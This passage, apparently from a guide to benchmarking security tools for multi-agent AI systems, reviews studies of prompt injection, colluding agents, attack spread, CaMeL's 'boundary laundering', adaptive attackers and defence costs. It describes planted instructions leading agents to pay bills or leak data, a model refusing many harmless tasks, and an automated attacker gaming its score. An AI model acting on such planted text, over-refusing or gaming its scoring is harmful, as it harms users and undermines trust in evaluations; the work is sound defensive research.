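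An attack that gets past a protocol does not necessarily harm anyone. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) followed attacks through to the end of the task, using 975 pairs of runs that differed only in whether one participant, with ordinary privileges like a supplier's, misbehaved. Local success rates, for instance at getting the wrong service chosen, were often 90% or higher, but the share of these local successes that went on to harm the task ranged from 7.1% to 100%. At a local success rate of 90%, between about 6 and 90 runs in 100 would therefore be harmful.

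Liu, Gai and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether a participant has authority over the subject of its message. On finance tasks, the guard cut local success from 86% to 54% and their measure of task harm from 66% to 31%, but agents also completed fewer tasks. The tests did not cover collusion, such as two suppliers working together.

### Whether discussion weakens an attack

Agents that make a joint decision, such as which suppliers are reliable, can discuss their answers first. Discussion might expose a false statement or spread it. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests which happens. Five agents answer a task, read each other's answers and revise their own once, and then an orchestrator, a coordinating agent, makes the final decision. The benchmark combines 356 tasks, including 56 from AgentDojo, with six families of attack to give 3,958 test cases.

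Each attacked run is paired with a clean run that uses the same model, starting data and random seed. An attack on accuracy counts only if the clean run gave the right answer. For four of the families, Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on a single agent. They divided the debate result by the single-agent result to get an amplification factor, so a factor below 1 means debate weakened the attack.

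Debate usually helped on factual questions. When the attacker planted false documents among the agents' reference material, the factor was 0.74. Debate usually hurt in office work, where attacks hidden in files and emails became stronger in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one case, the user asked only for a change of address, but the attack led the agents to an unpaid bill. A single agent read the bill and did not pay it. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended paying it, all five recommended paying after discussion, and the orchestrator sent the money.

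The factor is a ratio, so it becomes infinite when the single agent never fails. Four of the published factors are infinite, and each could result from one failure or fifty. Testers should also report the two failure rates.

With GPT-4o, three colluding agents out of five turned 28.3% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 11.3% when the three lied independently. Collusion would probably have done much more damage under a majority vote, but the orchestrator can weigh the agents' evidence instead of counting votes. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it.

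The same attack changed 6.9% of correct answers with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. These percentages fit 4 of 58 and 2 of 61 answers, while GPT-4o's figure fits 15 of 53. Both newer models clearly resisted the attack better than GPT-4o, but the counts are too small to rank the two newer models.

*MADBench* also reports how often agents read or changed something without permission, but does not subtract how often this happens in clean runs. In one attacked run, the orchestrator saved a file when the task required only an answer. This broke the task's rules but did not help the attacker.

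### Measuring how far an attack spreads

A single success rate cannot distinguish an attack that stops at the first agent from one that reaches the whole team. Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, proposed measures for this, along with four scenarios in which to use them, but did not run the benchmark. The main measures are:

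- blast radius, the number of agents the attack compromises, including the first
- compromise rate, which is the blast radius divided by the number of agents
- chain length, the number of steps from the first compromised agent to the furthest
- amplification factor, the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects (not the ratio of the same name in *MADBench*)
- detection and containment, meaning how many agents the attack reaches before the system stops it.

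Suppose the furniture maker has four agents, one each to read quotations, bargain, keep records and make payments. A planted statement passes from the quotation reader to the bargaining agent and then to the record keeper. The blast radius is 3, the compromise rate is 75% and the chain length is 2. An attack that reached only the payment agent would have a blast radius of 1 but could cost far more, so a benchmark also needs a measure of harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest a severity scale from 0 to 5.

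They also give a formula for the chance that an agent becomes compromised. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that it accepts a bad message from each compromised agent it trusts, then

P(compromised) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

With two compromised colleagues and a 30% chance for each, the result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. This is correct only if the two chances are independent. They may not be if both colleagues repeat the same text, because an agent that rejects it once will probably reject it again.

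The amplification factor also needs care, because it is informative only in the early steps of an attack, before the attack runs out of agents to infect. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the spread of a disease, which grows when each case causes more than one new case. But the average over a finished outbreak is always below 1. In the example above, three compromised agents caused two new infections, which gives 0.67.

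The proposal ends with a composite score out of 100, with weighted penalties subtracted for compromise, harm and slow detection. The tester chooses the weights, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two tools, so the separate measures are more useful to a buyer.

### Four gaps across 44 evaluations

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 of the 42 also test a defence, so someone choosing a tool will find much more evidence that systems fail than evidence about what prevents failure. The other two works measure privacy without an attacker, which is close to what the furniture maker needs to catch unprompted disclosures.

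One of the four gaps Yang and colleagues identify is that few works isolate the effect of interaction. Twenty-one works study a failure that could also happen to a single agent, but only six of them run the single-agent version. Thirty-six study something that has no single-agent version, and 12 of those vary the relation between the agents while keeping the rest of the system the same.

Thirteen of the works calculate an attack success rate, but the rates are not comparable because the works count different things. Suppose a supplier sends ten messages in each of 100 negotiations, and in 20 of the negotiations exactly one message gets the buyer to reveal its budget. The success rate is 2% per message and 20% per negotiation, or 100% if one leak is enough to count the whole system as broken. Twenty works keep a full trace of each run, but only one of them records which events depended on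 which, so the others give little help in deciding where to put a defence.

Benchmarks are also difficult to reuse. Thirty-nine works compare two or more conditions, but their tasks, attacks and checks come in different formats, and moving an attack from one benchmark to another takes extra programming. Only 18 state exactly how many agents took part.

The last gap is that nearly all the systems are closed. Membership is fixed in 42 of the works, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. These works provide almost no evidence about a marketplace where an attacker can register more agents during the test.

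### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A program that checks the final state is usually the best judge when the policy concerns a recorded fact. It gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, and an attacker's instructions cannot change its verdict. It works well for the payment rule if it also records attempted payments and fees.

The disclosure rule is harder to check. A program can search messages for "£10,000" but will miss a hint. The £500 test from the disclosure policy can catch hints, because each supplier's agent can enter its estimate in a form for a program to check. But the test catches only what that agent worked out, and a more capable agent might have learned more from the same messages.

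People can judge hints and context, and they can find errors in automatic checks. *SecOPD* reports a manual review of 46 maths problems that the original model had got right and the defended model had apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the defended model's answer was correct and the checker had mishandled its format, and only four were real errors of reasoning. But human review is slow, and reviewers need a written rule or they will disagree about what counts as a hint.

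The remaining option is to have a language model read each conversation and decide whether it contains a disclosure. A model can handle thousands of negotiations and recognise many indirect disclosures. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model judges because an attack that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. Even when the judge isn't attacked, its ordinary mistakes can outnumber the real successes if few attacks succeed.

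In a hypothetical set of 10,000 negotiations, suppliers actually learn the budget in 1%. The judge catches 90% of real leaks (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of the negotiations without one (its specificity).

- Of the 100 real leaks, the judge reports 90.
- Of the 9,900 clean negotiations, it wrongly reports 2%, which is 198.
- It therefore reports 288 leaks, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms.

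The error also makes improvements look smaller. If a better filter halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.4%. With this judge, reported rates are too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above.

If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula from medical testing recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

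Here that is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, or 1%.

The correction is only as accurate as the two figures it uses. Suppose people check 1,000 clean negotiations and find that the judge wrongly flags 20. The estimated specificity is 98%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 96.9% to 98.7%. Over that range, the corrected leak rate varies from zero to about 1.8%. The tester should also measure the judge's errors separately for each tool, since a filter that rewrites messages may make them easier or harder to judge.

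When leaks are rare, it is often better to have people review everything the judge flags. In this example they would read 288 conversations instead of 10,000 and confirm 90 leaks. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true total of 100. To estimate that sensitivity, the tester still needs people to look for leaks among the conversations the judge cleared, including conversations with the kinds of attack the judge might miss.

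### Matching the benchmark to the claim

None of these benchmarks tests whether a buyer's agent keeps its budget secret while bargaining, so the furniture maker's tester would have to build that part. AgentDojo's banking environment is a reasonable base. The tester could add five supplier agents that reply to the buyer's agent, draw a new budget for each run, and put injection points in quotations and delivery terms. Some suppliers should be honest, and some of their documents should contain legitimate instructions.

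Two trial runs would then show whether the benchmark works. An agent with no filter should leak the budget more often than guessing would explain, and a filter that blocks every message should score badly on completed purchases. If either run gives a different result, the tester needs to fix the benchmark before comparing tools.

The checklist below starts from the claim, because a benchmark that suits one claim can be useless for another.

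| If the claim is that the tool... | The benchmark needs... | A place to start |
|---|---|---|
| blocks instructions planted in documents | legitimate instructions as well as planted ones, and user tasks that need the same tools as the attack | AgentDojo, with additions |
| keeps a secret during bargaining | opponents that answer back, a numerical test of what they learned, and runs with no attacker | A new benchmark |
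| prevents wrong payments | a check on the final state that includes fees and failed attempts | AgentDojo's bank |
| verifies who other agents are and what they may do | a real protocol, a realistic mix of genuine and fake agents, and a check for harm at the end of the task | A2ASecBench or Agent-Canary-Mas |
| limits the damage from a compromised agent | access to internal messages, and measures of both spread and harm | PEAR, with the measures from Sharma and colleagues |
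| protects a group decision from colluding members | clean twin runs, several numbers of colluders, and a rule about who can join | MADBench, for fixed membership |
| makes a multi-agent system as safe as a single agent | the same attack on both, with the two rates reported separately | MADBench |
| leaks less than a rival tool | the same cases for both tools, enough runs to detect the difference, and a judge whose errors the tester has measured for each | Any of these, if its attacks match the threat model |

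## Scoring security, usefulness and cost together

A benchmark run produces counts of leaked budgets, stray payments and finished purchases, along with the amount of money spent. To compare tools, the tester has to turn these figures into scores. The tester should choose the formulas before looking at the results, because a tool's maker can usually find a formula that ranks its own product first.

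### Four rates

Suppose a tester runs a purchasing agent on 200 ordinary purchases and 200 purchases in which a supplier tries to divert the payment, first without a security tool and then with one. The numbers are invented.

| Score | What it counts | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Purchases completed when nobody attacks | 160 of 200 (80%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
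| Attack success rate | Attacked purchases in which money goes astray | 80 of 200 (40%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Utility under attack | Attacked purchases that the agent still completes correctly | 100 of 200 (50%) | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| False alarm rate | Ordinary purchases in which the tool blocks something harmless | Does not apply | 24 of 200 (12%) |

In this example, the tool makes the agent more useful during an attack but less useful otherwise. If suppliers attack one purchase in 1,000, the 72% figure applies to almost all of the buyer's purchases. Utility under attack still matters, because a supplier that cannot steal anything may be able to stop the company from buying from other suppliers.

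If the right hinges arrive but some money also goes where it shouldn't, the tester has to decide whether the purchase was completed "correctly". The table counts it as a failure, because counting it as completed would make a tool that lets attacks through look better than it is.

A false alarm rate means little without its unit, such as messages or purchases. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a purchase takes 40 messages, and the errors are independent, then 33% of purchases will hit at least one false alarm. Some of those purchases still go through, because the agent rewords the message and tries again. The false alarm rate therefore doesn't determine benign utility, and the tester needs to measure both.

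### Why security alone is a bad score

A tool that blocks every message has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, and weak agents can also look more secure than they are. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran the same attacks on several undefended models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and only 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks and Flash Lite completed 27.8%. An agent that often fails at its user's tasks will probably also fail at the attacker's.

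A system's usefulness does not predict its security either. Hagag and colleagues varied the roles, memory and connections of multi-agent systems across six models and found no correlation between security and performance. The arrangement of agents that was safest in one environment was the riskiest in another. Testers therefore have to measure both security and performance in the setting the buyer cares about.

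### Plotting usefulness against security

Evaluators usually plot security and usefulness together, with the share of attacks stopped on the horizontal axis and the share of tasks completed on the vertical axis. Each tool is a point, and better tools lie further up and to the right. One tool dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. A buyer who cares only about those two measures can discard every dominated tool. The remaining tools form a frontier, and choosing among them means trading usefulness against security. If cost is added as a third axis, a tool must be at least as good on all three axes and better on at least one to dominate another.

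In the invented example, neither option dominates, because the tool stops 98% of attacks instead of 60% but completes 72% of ordinary purchases instead of 80%. If a rival tool stopped 90% and completed 70%, the first tool would appear to dominate it. With 200 runs each, though, the two-point gap in completed purchases could easily be due to chance, so only the difference in security is worth reporting.

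The plot also allows a comparison with a deliberately crude defence, switching the agent off at random. A tool that does no better than this is not distinguishing attacks from ordinary business. Switching the agent off for half of all purchases halves both the attack success rate and the number of completed purchases. To cut attack success from 40% to 2% this way, the company would have to switch the agent off 95% of the time, and only 4% of its purchases would be completed. With the tool in the example, 72% are completed.

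### The multi-agent security tax

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) includes a plot of this kind for a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents began a normal research task, the experimenters sent one of them an instruction designed to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Compromised agents often passed the instruction on in their own words. The experimenters ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using 12 different malicious messages.

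There were two kinds of defence, each with a passive and an active version. One added safety instructions to every agent's system prompt. The other, which Peigné and colleagues call a vaccine, gave the agent a false memory of handling a malicious request safely. The passive versions only encouraged refusal, while the active ones also encouraged the agent to act against the spread, for instance by warning other agents.

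To measure how much these defences reduced the agents' usefulness, the experimenters gave the agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
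| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

A tester who counted only explosions would rate the two sets of instructions about as highly as the active vaccine. The second column shows that the instructions made agents suspicious of nearly everything. A laboratory that shut down at random in 45% of runs would match the passive instructions' 87.2% and still accept about 48% of harmless requests, so those instructions did barely better than the random switch.

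The instructions accounted for almost all of the "tax" in the study's title. On average, nothing else in the table beat the active vaccine on either measure, though its half-point lead over no defence on harmless requests is far too small to count. Results also differed between models. With GPT-4 Turbo, both sets of instructions prevented every explosion while the active vaccine allowed three in 36, so a laboratory using that model had a real choice between the two approaches. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, passive instructions lowered both scores.

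Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for cooperating well. An agent might accept all six of the study's harmless requests and still coordinate badly. The attacks were also simple and did not adapt to the defence. A better version of the study would count finished experiments, as a purchasing benchmark counts finished purchases.

### CaMeL between agents

CaMeL, the design that Garby and colleagues reran on banking tasks, adds much more overhead but has a much stronger claim to security. Its planning model, which never reads untrusted text, writes a short program that lists every step. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Text in a quotation can affect which planned branch the program follows, but it cannot add a step.

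Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection does not hold when agents delegate work to one another. In their demonstration, a user asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's requests like a user's. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

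Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that was untrusted on one side of the boundary between agents becomes trusted on the other. They also prove that if users can ask agents to pass the results of one tool to another, then in any system of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source, at least one request exposes the system to boundary laundering.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter does not let the instruction depend on anything a tool returned. For example, the furniture maker's quotation reader could ask the bargaining agent to "reply to the offer in the attached variable", and the bargaining agent's planning model would plan the reply without seeing the supplier's words.

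To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which keeps AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 949 attacked pairs but divides each environment's tools among two to four specialist agents under a coordinator. Without defences, the five models completed about 68% of tasks on average in both benchmarks, so dividing the tools did not make the tasks harder overall.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
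|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. The share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 44%, and then to 35%. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further loss of usefulness with multi-CaMeL as generally modest. That is fair for Fable 5 but harder to accept for GPT-4.1, which lost another 13 of its 97 tasks in exchange for stopping about 5 more attacks out of 949.

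Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to commit to a program before seeing any data. Suppose a quotation shows that the hinges need a separate customs payment. An ordinary agent can add the payment after reading the quotation, but a CaMeL agent can make it only if its program already allowed for one. In other runs, an agent could not find the requested records and returned similar ones, and the program continued with the wrong data.

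Multi-CaMeL also lowered scores on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work with no attacks. Over 112 tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% without a defence to 79.5% with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 fell from 81.2% to 48.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses in more capable models, but with five models it is only suggestive, and Fable 5, one of the two strongest, lost 20 points. Fable 5's figures on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret since it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of three tasks.

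For GPT-5.5, using no defence dominates both versions of CaMeL on this benchmark, because no attack succeeded even without a defence and the defences reduced the model's usefulness by up to 20 points. When no attack works without the tool, the benchmark can measure the tool's drawbacks but not its benefit. GPT-5.5 may still need protection, because the attacks were AgentDojo's fixed ones, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in a large public competition broke every frontier model tested.

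The zeros for multi-CaMeL also cover less than the furniture maker needs. The experiments ran with CaMeL's rules about where data may go switched off, so they tested whether an attacker could add steps to a plan, but not whether an agent gives away its budget in a step the plan already contains.

### What the tool costs to run

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and usually charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that CaMeL, tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. A simple filter that cleans incoming text used 2.67 times the output tokens but only 0.51 times the input tokens, presumably because it shortened what the agent read.

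The input and output token ratios have to be converted into money separately. Suppose an undefended task uses 20,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $8 per million, so it costs 4.8 cents. With CaMeL the task would cost about 13.5 cents, and with the filter about 4.2 cents. The filter would cost less than no defence even though it more than doubles the output tokens. It would cost more than no defence on a task with few input tokens and many output tokens.

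Delay matters when a transaction has a deadline. A guard model that takes three seconds to check each message adds two minutes to a purchase of 40 messages. The furniture maker would not notice, but an agent bidding in an auction that closes in one minute would lose. Tests should report the slowest runs as well as the average, because a guard that is usually quick but occasionally takes a minute would also cause the agent to lose auctions.

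Failed tasks cost money whether the agent tries again or a person takes over, but the average cost per attempt doesn't reflect this. An agent that spends 10 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs 40 cents per completed task.

Paying for human approval can easily cost more than running the model. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, someone has to review about 100 false alarms for every real attack. At two minutes each, that is more than three hours of work. After so many false alarms, the reviewer will also be tempted to approve everything, so tests of the attack success rate should include a realistic reviewer, or at least a realistic number of alarms.

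Published tests are more likely to leave out upkeep than any other cost. CaMeL's planning model must be given the exact format of each tool's output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document it for every tool. They reasonably call this a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools, but a company whose suppliers keep changing their systems would have to repeat it.

An attacker may also try to run up a system's costs. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun list attacks that trap an agent in loops or make it produce enormous outputs, which they call "Denial of Cash", and propose a measure of how susceptible a system is to them. A security tool that rechecks or retries suspicious material could add to these costs, so the tester should report the cost of attacked runs separately from that of ordinary ones.

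Few studies make such comparisons easy. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on agents that do security work and found that the papers often assessed agents in ways that could not be compared. It notes that an agent's final success does not show whether it used a practical amount of time and money.

### When the tool pays for itself

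A break-even calculation expresses security, usefulness and cost in dollars. Suppose a company uses the purchasing agent from the first table. Each attempted purchase costs $0.40 without the tool and $0.90 with it, and each successful attack loses the company $5,000. The company wants to know how often attacks must happen before the tool is worth buying.

When nobody attacks, each attempt without the tool costs $0.40 and the agent succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed purchase costs $0.40 ÷ 0.80 = $0.50. With the tool, each attempt costs $0.90 and the agent succeeds 72% of the time, so a completed purchase costs $0.90 ÷ 0.72 = $1.25, or $0.75 more.

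Let q be the share of attempts that somebody attacks. Without the tool, the company loses an average of q × 40% × $5,000, or $2,000q, per attempt. It needs 1.25 attempts for each completed purchase, so it loses $2,500q per completed purchase. With the tool, it loses an average of q × 2% × $5,000, or $100q, per attempt. It needs about 1.39 attempts for each completed purchase, so it loses about $139q. The tool therefore saves about $2,361q per completed purchase.

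The two sides balance when $2,361q = $0.75, so q is about 0.00032, or 1 in 3,150. If attackers target a larger share of attempts than that, the tool pays for itself. In general, with c for the cost of an attempt, u for the share of tasks completed, a for the attack success rate and L for the loss,

cost per completed task = (c + q × a × L) ÷ u

and the break-even point is the q at which this comes out the same with and without the tool.

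Without the tool, the company makes 25,000 attempts to complete 20,000 purchases in a year. At the break-even rate, attackers target about 8 of those attempts and succeed in about 3, which costs the company roughly $15,900. With the tool, the company pays an extra $15,000 in running costs and loses about $900 to the rare attack that succeeds, for about the same total.

The calculation assumes that the company retries a failed purchase until it works, that every attempt is equally exposed to attack, and that an attack does not change the chance of completing the purchase. The table changes one assumption at a time.

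| Change to the example | The tool pays if attackers target more than about... |
|---|---|
| None | 1 attempt in 3,150 |
| A successful attack loses $500 instead of $5,000 | 1 in 315 |
| With the tool, the agent completes 36% of tasks instead of 72% | 1 in 1,110 |
| A person approves each attempt, at 50 cents a time | 1 in 1,630 |
| Upkeep costs $5,000 a year, spread over 1,000 completed purchases | 1 in 410 |
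| A person finishes each failed purchase for $10, with no retries | 1 in 1,460 |
| Attacks succeed 20% of the time against the tool, instead of 2% | 1 in 1,480 |
| Attacks succeed 36% of the time against the tool | It never pays |

In the last row, extra attempts exactly cancel out the drop from 40% without the tool to 36% with it. The tool makes the agent fail more often, so the company has to make more attempts, and each one gives attackers another chance.

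The same calculation applies to upgrading from one tool to another. This example uses GPT-4.1's results on MultiAgentDojo and assumes that both versions of CaMeL cost $0.90 per attempt and that a successful attack loses $5,000. Upgrading from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL would pay off only if attackers targeted more than about 1 task in 50, because multi-CaMeL completes many fewer tasks and the attack success rate was already only 0.5%. However, the attacks behind that 0.5% were not designed to cross the boundary between agents. If an attacker who knew about boundary laundering succeeded 40% of the time, the break-even point would move to about 1 task in 4,100.

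The average loss is also a poor guide if one attack could ruin the company. A company with $20,000 in the bank should probably pay more than the break-even price to avoid a small chance of losing $50,000, just as people pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires.

### Counting costs in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, from a neighbouring field, is the largest public attempt to score quality, speed and accuracy together and to publish the cost. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. The seven finalists built systems that looked for flaws in real open-source software and repaired them without human help. In the final, which lasted about 143 hours, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

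*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition was scored. A proof that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6, because a repair is worth more to the people who maintain the software. The points available fell over time, to half by the deadline. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score for the whole challenge, gently at first and then more steeply. The penalty was almost nothing for a team that was right 90% of the time, 6% for one that was right half the time, and 13% for one that was right 40% of the time.

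This penalty took points away for false alarms, and it changed the ranking. The team from Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 of them for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million.

Reliability mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues found that simple, widely available methods could solve about half of the flaws in the same software under laboratory conditions. They concluded that a system that only applied these methods reliably would have placed in the top three. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Buyers are right to care about this, since a crashed system repairs nothing, but it means the final scores don't cleanly measure which team had the best ideas.

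DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the cost as about $152 per competition task. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides shown on stage by Carney, the programme's manager, define this as the cost of one successful proof, repair, assessment of a report, or "bundle" that links such items. A flaw that a team proved, repaired and bundled therefore counts as at least three successes. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, instead reported the figure as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability.

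Carney's slides also give the total spending as $359,000. If DARPA got the $152 by dividing this total by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 successes. The teams found only 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. Even if all seven teams had proved, repaired and bundled every one of them, and had correctly judged all 13 reports that the organisers sent out, they would have had only about 1,600 successes, so the count would have to include repeats. One team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed, according to Zhang and colleagues, and those may account for much of the difference.

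The teams repaired 43 of the planted flaws between them. Dividing the total spending by 43 gives about $8,300, or 55 times the published figure. This overstates the price of using one system, because it includes the spending of seven teams working on the same flaws and leaves out the real flaws they found and repaired. Both figures are calculated correctly from the same spending, but a buyer comparing them with the price of a human expert would reach opposite conclusions.

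DARPA also corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised the share that the teams had found from 77% to 86%, although no system had found another flaw. Publishing the counts alongside the percentages made the correction easy to follow.

The teams spent only $82,000 of the $359,000 on language models, so a cost measure based on tokens would have missed more than three quarters of the spending. The winner, Team Atlanta, used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credit, about $103,000 in total. It accounted for 29% of all spending and earned 32% of all points, so it paid slightly less per point than the average.

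Checking the work also costs money. When Zhang and colleagues had two simple AI agents repair the flaws, the model fees came to $341. People who read the repairs found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong, despite passing every automatic check. The reading took two person-weeks, which at an assumed $50 an hour is $4,000, nearly 12 times the model fees. An agent would therefore look much more expensive if its cost included the human time needed to catch its mistakes.

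### Why prices date quickly

Providers change their prices and replace their models, so a published cost can soon be out of date. For example, if the model fees for a given level of performance fell tenfold within a year, fees published at the start of that year would be ten times the current ones by the end.

If the running costs in the purchasing example are all model fees, a 13-fold fall in those fees moves the break-even point from 1 attempt in 3,150 to about 1 in 41,000. A tool that was too expensive for a low-risk business last year may be worth buying this year. But if every attempt also needs a 50-cent human approval, that cost does not fall with model fees, and the break-even point only moves from 1 in 1,630 to about 1 in 3,140.

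The same applies to DARPA's $152. If model fees fell tenfold and cloud computing costs stayed the same, the total would drop to about $121, whereas dividing the whole figure by ten would give $15.

Switching to a newer or smaller model to save money can also change the security results. On MultiAgentDojo, without defenses, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with one model and 0% with another. A tester can therefore recalculate the cost of an old result from new prices only if the model stays the same. If the model changes, the tester has to run the attacks again.

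To let others recompute a cost, a tester should publish:

- the exact version of each model, the date of the test and the prices used
- input and output tokens for every attempt, with the tool's own tokens listed separately and any discount for reused text
- computing time and the type of machine, for anything that does not run on a model provider's service
- the number of attempts, completed tasks, refusals, crashes and retries, as counts
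- the time each run took, including the slowest
- minutes of human work, divided into approvals, corrections and checking
- the hours spent on setting up the tool and maintaining it
- all of these for ordinary and attacked runs separately.

With such a record, a buyer can estimate costs using current token prices, local wages and its own estimate of the loss from an attack. Some of the record will still go out of date. Peters-Gill and colleagues released their code but accessed the models through an outside service, and they warn that an exact rerun may depend on the same model versions remaining available.

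## Testing with automated attackers that adapt to the tool

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL with AgentDojo's static attack set, a fixed list of attacks whose writers had not seen the tool. A low attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence of security because nobody has adapted the attacks to the tool. The tool's maker has also usually seen the list, and may have trained the tool on it or adjusted the settings until the attacks stopped working.

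In an adaptive test, the attacker, usually a language model, revises its attempts in response to the particular tool and how it behaves.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers had published many defences that they said prevented this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, seven of which relied on hiding the signal that standard attacks follow. New attacks that worked around the missing signal broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

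By 2020, researchers who proposed defences were trying to run adaptive attacks themselves, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined. With one of these defences, the classifier was right on 19% of the altered images under a standard package of automated attacks, but on 0% under an attack designed for that defence.

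Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image-classifier defences were a decade ago, because most researchers reuse old attack lists or run generic attacks with little compute. Language models are also harder to attack automatically. Skilled people still often fool them better than algorithms do, even though algorithms that need little compute beat people at fooling image classifiers.

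### Propose, run, score, revise

An adaptive test is a loop. The attacker proposes some text. The tester plants it in, for example, a supplier's quotation, then runs the agent with the tool switched on and scores what happens. The attacker sees the result, keeps its most promising attempts and revises them.

An attacker scored only on "worked" or "failed" learns almost nothing while every attempt is failing, so Nasr and colleagues had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. For the disclosure rule, the score can be the error in the attacker's estimate of the budget. The attacker can calculate this error in practice runs because it sets the budget itself. A drop in the error from £3,000 to £1,200 is progress, even though the policy counts only estimates within £500.

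Automated attackers also learn to raise their score in ways that don't test the defence. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker did this by repeating a string many times, which exploited a tendency of language models. The researchers therefore checked every reported success by hand.

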